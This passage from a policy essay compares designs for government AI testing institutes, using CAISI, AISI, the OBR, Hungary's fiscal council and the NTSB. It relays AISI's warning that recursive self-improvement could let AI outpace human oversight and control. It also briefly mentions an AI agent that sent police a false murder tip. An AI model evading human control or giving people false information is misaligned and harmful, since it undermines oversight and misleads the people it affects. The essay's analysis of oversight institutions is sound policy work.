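Transformer's description of CAISI as sidelined rests on more than these decisions. President Trump's order of 2 June asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but put agencies other than CAISI in charge of the classified assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says a national-security memo of the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats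 but left out CAISI. It also says White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the officials completed the order. This may explain why the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

Some evidence points the other way. CAISI kept testing models throughout, and its director met Anthropic during the dispute. Anthropic lists CAISI among the offices it worked with while the government prepared the June order. Transformer itself mentions a report that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion.

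On the scale above, the government consulted CAISI about Anthropic's models, but no public evidence shows that CAISI changed a decision. "Sidelined" is therefore a better description of the order of 12 June and the delay to GPT-5.6 than of the lifting of the controls.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI reached its head of government more directly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this trend was accelerating. In the trend's strongest form, "recursive self-improvement", AI would build more capable AI without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times, but said it was highly uncertain how far the trend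 would go.

They were more definite about safety techniques, which they said had "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report. If so, waiting for clear evidence would be risky, and the current lack of clear signs doesn't settle whether it has begun.

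The directors' overall conclusion was that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham included those words when he read the conclusion to MPs, so the main caveat reached Parliament, whereas the Blair government left caveats out of its 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. But LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also told MPs "we're at the tipping point" where AI could cause significant harm, which sounds more certain than the directors' conclusion.

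### What can be traced to the letter

Number 10 published a long list of measures with the warning. Some were new, and others were already under way.

| Measure | Status before the letter | Likely link to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | New | Plausible, but no document shows it |
| "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI safety | Britain was already due to lead the G20 in 2027; the proposal was new | Plausible |
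| AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami | New | Closest, because AISI will write them |
| Inquiry into the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a review of all departments' defences | New | Weak; the attack prompted both |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences | Already in the Budget | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already before Parliament | None |
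| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Already in preparation | None |

The compact would rest on four principles. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must benefit the public. These principles fit the letter's concerns, but they are too common in debates about AI to identify the letter as their source. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, had also called for testing and independent evaluators in November.

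The timing also makes it unlikely that the letter was the only cause. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and officials are unlikely to have devised a committee and an international agreement overnight. 10 Downing Street refers to the prime minister's conversations with AISI "over recent days", so the institute may have shaped the plans before its directors signed the letter. Alternatively, officials may have prepared the plans for other reasons and used the letter to explain them.

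Burnham's testimony points to another influence. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and said that minister, Kanishka Narayan, had greatly improved his colleagues' understanding of AI. The attack on the work and pensions department a few days earlier also made the subject urgent. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the commentator Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

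The letter therefore passes the tests for being read and being consulted. It probably affected what Burnham said and may have affected what he announced, but no budget or rule can be traced to it. AISI's earlier work may have helped to win the £500 million. Checking this would require looking at what AISI and its department told the Treasury before the Budget.

### Publication as influence and danger

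Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, which brought the warning to people who could not have attended a private briefing. Publication has helped AISI reach more people before. On 15 April 2026, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models could now do hacking work that used to need rare skills. The trade body techUK told its members about the letter in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) and added AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at hacking than any model the institute had tested before. AISI's published test let companies' security staff examine the evidence instead of taking the ministers' warning on trust.

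A published finding is also harder for officials to ignore, because legislators and journalists can ask what they did about it.

Publishing findings antagonises companies whose models do badly, and a minister who has just approved a model will not welcome evidence that it is dangerous. Detailed reports can also help attackers. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it cannot publish its full methods and research aims because its work is sensitive.

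### The halt to CAISI's assessments

About a week after Trump's order of 2 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The newspaper's sources said CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some of the sources thought Cairncross and his allies were trying to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together.

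The instruction was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order, but ABC News reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, because CAISI published the October guidance on AI agents and seems to have kept publishing something on Chinese models over the summer. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that the centre had dropped information on content manipulation from its latest work, which implies that it still published other parts.

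Questions from Congress began before August, the date ABC News gives for the first of them. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued by Republican senator Ted Budd's office on 30 June, shows that he had by then written to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked for CAISI to resume publishing "to the extent possible", which leaves room to keep some research secret. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about the wider process for restricting access to models. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Representative Ro Khanna's letter about CAISI followed ten days later.

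Such letters may go unanswered. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) doesn't specify whether any of them concerned CAISI.

The rules for the new testing system are secret too. The White House finished them in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite an earlier agreement to settle a lawsuit over them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders can't see what the government tests for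 or what CAISI finds, so they can't tell whether a decision followed the evidence.

Legislators have also sometimes struggled to reach AISI, though this is a much smaller problem than an order to stop publishing. In a letter on the UK Parliament's website, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained in September that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested it in July. AISI then proposed a date during a recess, when members were unavailable.

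### Three rules for publishing results

An institute could publish everything, publish after a delay, or brief officials in private and give the public a summary.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Outsiders can check results while the model is current | Helps attackers, and may cost the institute access to models |
| Publish after a delay | Developers can fix flaws first, and officials have time to prepare | The result may be out of date when it appears |
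| Brief in private, with a public summary | Officials can hear secret or commercially sensitive findings | Officials can soften or withhold the summary |

Publishing everything makes sense for tests of models that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw access. It is unsuitable for detailed findings on weapons or unfixed security flaws. As long as developers provide unreleased models voluntarily, it would also make them reluctant to do so.

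Delaying publication is normal practice in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The maker has time to act but knows it can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Ninety days is a long time in AI, however. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. A report on Mythos 5 published 90 days after its release would have come out six days after Mythos 5.1. An institute that tests models before release could avoid much of this problem by counting the 90 days from when it first tells the developer about a flaw.

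Private briefing suits officials who must decide quickly, and the public can still learn something from a summary such as AISI's trends report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to get around a model's safeguards, but without the models' names, a customer can't tell which developer improved.

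CAISI's present arrangement for American models is close to private briefing without the summary. Requiring a summary would help only if officials could not postpone it indefinitely, as the June order seems to have allowed. Publishing after a fixed delay gives better protection because results come out by default, so an official who wants to keep one secret has to decide to stop it and may have to explain why.

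Even a legal duty to publish needs someone to enforce it. The Pentagon's weapons testers restricted access to their annual reports despite such a duty, and members of Congress could only write to demand an explanation, as Military Times reported. The members knew what to ask for because the reports had been public for years. If CAISI's results stay private from the start, Congress may not know which tests to ask about.

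## Designs compared under likely shocks

A duty to publish is easier to enforce when people are waiting for the result. Every government has to present a budget, and investors, journalists and opposition parties want to know whether its figures are credible. In Britain the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts behind the budget, so outsiders notice immediately if one is missing. An AI institute with a similar regular task would be harder for a government to neglect without anyone noticing.

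### The Office for Budget Responsibility

George Osborne, a Conservative chancellor, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in May 2010, in the first weeks of the coalition government that also closed the Strategy Unit. Until then, the Treasury made the official forecasts, and critics suspected it of adjusting them to suit ministers' targets.

The UK Parliament established the office in law the next year. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011) requires the OBR to forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice a year and publish the results. The OBR has "complete discretion" in how it does this. The Treasury can issue guidance on timing but not on methods, and the office can demand relevant information from any minister or department. It may not assess alternative policies, which keeps it out of arguments about what a government should do instead.

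A committee of three leads the forecasting. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss any of them, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

These protections did not stop the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, from announcing large tax cuts without an OBR forecast in September 2022. Government bond prices fell sharply, and he lost his job within a month. Investors might have reacted badly to the tax cuts anyway, but the missing forecast gave them another reason for alarm.

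In 2024 a Labour government closed the gap by requiring the Treasury to request a forecast before ministers announce any large tax or spending measure. If the Treasury doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own estimate of the cost. Temporary responses to emergencies are exempt.

Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, estimate from international studies that fiscal rules with an independent monitor save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year in interest. The estimate does not separate the monitor's effect from that of the rules. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, warns that such a monitor may just reflect a government's existing commitment to fiscal discipline, in which case some of the saving would have happened without the monitor.

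The OBR still depends on the Treasury for money because it has to negotiate its budget from within the Treasury's allocation. It had 55 staff in March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). Curtice and colleagues report that the Belgian office with similar forecasting duties has twice as many staff as the OBR, and the Dutch one about three times as many.

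The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to a budget forecast. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. According to the OBR's annual report, the two remaining committee members led the office jointly in the meantime. Israel's commission, by contrast, had only one commissioner and stopped functioning when that commissioner left.

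Critics on the left and right have called for the OBR to be reformed or abolished, according to the economist Simon Wren-Lewis's Mainly Macro post *Fiscal watchdogs, pluralist democracy, technocracy and evidence based policy* (2026). In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls to fundamentally change the office's position or independence (*Don’t shoot the messenger*, 2026).

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

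Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council by law in November 2008 and gave it tasks much like those the OBR later received. Its three members had nine-year terms, and parliament elected them unanimously. Public bodies had to supply any data the council needed within two weeks. The fullest account comes from George Kopits, who chaired the council and so is not a neutral source.

The council first criticised a Socialist government for ignoring parts of the new law. Fidesz then won two-thirds of the seats in the 2010 election. That November the council judged the government's medium-term budget projections far too optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of what it had requested. The government went further, disbanding the council's staff and replacing its members with an unpaid part-time chair and two officials who already had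 other jobs. Their remaining task was to give a general opinion on the budget bill.

In *Credibility and Flexibility*, Domokos argues that the changes of 2010 and 2011 strengthened the council's mandate. He headed the State Audit Office, whose president was one of the two officials on the new council. He is right about the council's formal powers, because under the new constitution parliament could not adopt a budget without its consent. But without analysts, the council had little independent basis for refusing.

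Both countries had annual budgets, so a recurring event was not enough to protect the Hungarian council. One difference is that Britain's new government had founded its own watchdog, the OBR, while Hungary's had inherited one from its opponents. Fidesz could also change any law without another party's votes. Kopits thinks a fiscal watchdog has to prove its impartiality over at least two electoral cycles, and Hungary's had been working for less than two years. Britain's governing party has since changed, and the new one increased the OBR's powers.

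### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Congress first put it inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967. The encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board* notes that the board was supposed to be independent but got its money and administrative support through the department.

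The Department of Transportation housed the early NTSB and also regulated transport, so the board's investigations could find that the department's own rules or inspectors had contributed to a crash. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. CAISI is in a similar position. Its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American AI companies and can restrict their exports, so CAISI's tests may reflect badly on the department's decisions.

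The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. By August 2024 it had issued about 15,500 and closed more than 12,700. Recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the closed recommendations, or about two-thirds of all those issued. Some would probably have made the changes anyway, but the figures suggest that an office without regulatory power can still affect what companies do.

The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them to five-year terms. Those terms protect members only partly. President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

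Plane crashes create public demand for an explanation, and the law requires the board to investigate every civil aviation accident. Deciding which AI incidents deserve an investigation would be harder. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An institute that had to investigate every such case could run out of staff. The most serious incidents may also happen inside companies, where nobody else sees them.

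### What could play the budget's part for AI

Testing each major model release would bring an institute's results closest to an actual decision. The developer, its customers and officials would have a reason to read them while the model was current. However, the developer sets the release date and can claim that a new model is only a minor update. The workload could also be heavy. If six developers each released four major models a year, the institute would have to finish a test about every 15 days. By comparison, the OBR must produce two forecasts a year, and the Treasury must give it ten weeks' notice of a budget, according to evidence to the Treasury Committee (2026).

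Access is also a problem, because the OBR's legal right to information covers only what ministers and departments hold, and most of what an AI institute needs belongs to companies. A legislature could adapt the British rule of 2024 by requiring the institute to report publicly when a developer releases a major model without a test, and to publish whatever assessment it can make from outside. Companies could still refuse to cooperate, but the refusal would be public. Tests tied to release would also miss systems that a company uses only internally, including to build its next models.

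An annual risk report to the legislature would be easier to require. Its date wouldn't depend on a company, and an institute that had lost access to some models could still report on the others and list the gaps. The OBR has a similar duty to analyse the long-term sustainability of the public finances, and several witnesses praised that work to the Treasury Committee.

Nobody has to use an annual report. *Global Trends* also appeared on a regular schedule, and the administration ended it without naming a replacement. A report would attract more attention if ministers had to reply within a set period and legislators had to debate it before approving the institute's budget. It would still be too slow for urgent findings, so the institute would also need permission to publish between reports.

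Government departments buy AI systems every year, and a rule could prevent them from signing a contract until the institute had tested the model for the department's intended use. A developer that wanted the contract would have a reason to give the institute access, and a department that needed the system would have a reason to keep the institute open. Governments can often impose such conditions on their own purchases without regulating the whole industry.

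But a procurement role wouldn't cover models that governments don't buy, and departments would mostly want tests of reliability and data security, at the expense of research on loss of control. The institute would also face pressure to approve systems quickly. In the United States, the administration has already used purchasing as a political weapon in its dispute with Anthropic, and an institute that certified suppliers could be drawn into the next such dispute.

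Of the three, procurement is probably best for securing regular demand, and release testing for finding dangers early. The annual report would mainly serve as a backup if one of the others lapsed. An office also needs usable material, whichever event triggers its work. *OBR* (Brusnahan, 2026) reports that the office told MPs in November that much of the latest budget was not detailed enough to assess accurately.

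### Five designs and five shocks

The table compares five designs, assuming each has equally skilled testers. In the split design, a legally protected technical body does the testing, and a small team of its staff works beside the head of government. "Strong" means testing and reporting would probably continue much as before, and "weak" means one or both would probably stop. The ratings are judgements based on a few cases.

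| Design | Hostile new government | Sharp budget cut | Founding patron leaves | Company refuses access | Unwelcome finding before a major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the leader's office | Weak: the leader can close it without a vote | Mixed: safe while the leader wants it | Weak | Strong: the leader can press the company | Weak: the leader can keep it secret |
| Centre in a technical agency | Mixed: less visible, but easy to remake | Mixed: the agency can help it or sacrifice it | Strong | Weak: it can only ask | Mixed: ministers may withhold it |
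| Statutory body at arm's length | Strong, unless the government can rewrite the law alone | Weak without a separate budget | Strong | Mixed: depends on its legal powers | Strong if it must publish |
| Office of the legislature | Mixed: exposed to a new majority | Weak: one vote can end its funding | Strong if both parties govern it | Mixed: committees can demand evidence, but slowly | Mixed: free to publish, but easy to punish |
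| Split design | Strong under the same condition as the statutory body | Mixed: the liaison team is cheap, but testing isn't | Strong | Mixed: the leader may help | Strong if the technical body controls publication |

A unit in the leader's office would get the most help if a company withheld a model. AISI regained access in October after a minister lobbied the American government, and a prime minister could make the same request with more authority. The unit's other ratings reflect its dependence on one person, which also made earlier central units vulnerable. An unwelcome finding would reach the leader quickly, but a leader who had just praised the company or promised to use its model could order the staff not to publish.

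Losing a patron matters less to a centre in a technical agency, because the agency has its own managers and routines. CAISI kept testing through repeated changes of director. Being part of an agency could help or hurt a centre during a budget cut. NIST can lend a small centre laboratories and specialists, but its planned dismissals in 2025 would have fallen heavily on CAISI's recent hires. The agency has no power over developers, and political leaders can still interfere with its results, as Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks tried to do with the battery tests and the White House did with CAISI's publications.

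To dismantle a statutory body, a hostile government has to change the law in public. Hungary's government did that, so the protection is weakest when one party has a large majority in the legislature. Funding is the more common weakness, and the act that governs the OBR has a better arrangement for the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The office submits its budget to a commission of MPs, who review it after hearing the Treasury's advice. The office's head serves a single ten-year term, can be removed only after a vote of both houses, and can't work for the organisations the office audits for two years after leaving. A similar restriction on later jobs for an AI institute's director would reduce the risk of capture, although applying it to every tester would make recruitment much harder.

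Placing an institute under the legislature protects it from the executive better in the United States than in Britain, where the government usually controls the Commons. The US Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but kept the Congressional Budget Office, which was founded at about the same time as OTA and estimates what bills would cost. Congress could do without technology assessments more easily than it could budget without those estimates. Kopits adds that the budget office earned its reputation for impartiality by being equally critical of two administrations. Venezuela created an office largely on the same model, but President Hugo Chávez closed it in 2000 after three years.

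The split design would have the statutory body's protections and hear about decisions earlier. If a hostile leader expelled the liaison team, the institute would lose access to the centre but could continue testing and publishing, as an arm's-length body ordinarily does. That is probably the worst case. The liaison staff must keep working for the technical body, though. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan under which three CAISI officials would instead report to White House managers.

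The shocks don't occur equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile government arrives once every seven years and has a 50 per cent chance of ending the testing. That is an average risk of about 7 per cent a year. Suppose the institute also produces six unwelcome findings a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of provoking a minister to stop its work. The yearly risk from findings is then

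1 − (1 − 0.02)^6 = 0.11

or 11 per cent. A busy testing institute may therefore need protection from its current ministers more urgently than from their successors.

### When durability preserves the wrong office

Making an institute durable could be a mistake in a field that changes this quickly. A law passed in 2023 might have committed AISI to testing chatbots one at a time, just before companies began running large groups of agents. Officials would have to keep paying for the old tests, and the institute would employ specialists whom a newer body needed. Closing an office can also be right, as it was for the New Deal relief agencies that were no longer needed.

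Fixed duties are easier for fiscal watchdogs, because a budget in 2026 still consists of taxes, spending and borrowing. A legislature could give an AI institute a broad duty to assess the most capable systems and let its staff choose the tests, as the OBR's act leaves forecasting methods to the OBR. But a broad duty would also make it easier for a director to please ministers by dropping an awkward subject. Its act could name a few dangers the institute must always cover, such as loss of human control, and require it to explain its reasons publicly whenever it stops testing for any other danger.

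That would not settle who decides when the office itself is out of date. Ministers who dislike its findings have a reason to call it obsolete, and its managers have a reason to deny it.

### Review dates

A fixed review date would let a legislature correct a poor mandate without waiting for a crisis. The OBR must have an outside review at least once every five years, and the third appeared in February 2025. Its non-executive members, who oversee the office but don't write the forecasts, choose the reviewer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025). The chancellor therefore can't choose a hostile reviewer, although the non-executive members might choose a lenient one.

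The most important question about the review is what happens if nobody acts on it. The OBR continues unless Parliament changes the act that governs it. Under a sunset clause, like the five-year limit in the main House bill on CAISI, the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Opponents can then delay the renewal instead of having to win a vote for abolition. Supporters may have to accept a smaller budget or weaker duties to get the renewal passed in time.

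Even without a sunset clause, a review gives opponents a convenient occasion to act. Ministers can appoint a critic, ask only about cost, or hold the review just after an election, when they want quick savings. Staff may leave before it finishes. Suppose each review carries a 10 per cent chance of abolition. Two reviews in a decade would leave an 81 per cent chance of survival, but reviewing every two years would reduce it to

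(1 − 0.10)^5 = 0.59

or 59 per cent.

Five years is a long time to keep an unsuitable AI mandate, so the legislature could decide what the institute should do separately from whether it should exist. A panel chosen jointly by a cross-party committee and the institute's non-executives could review the institute's tasks every two years and publish recommendations. The institute and its basic powers would continue by default, and closing it would require a separate act. Ministers who thought the institute had become useless could still propose such an act, but they would have to explain who would do any testing that was still necessary.
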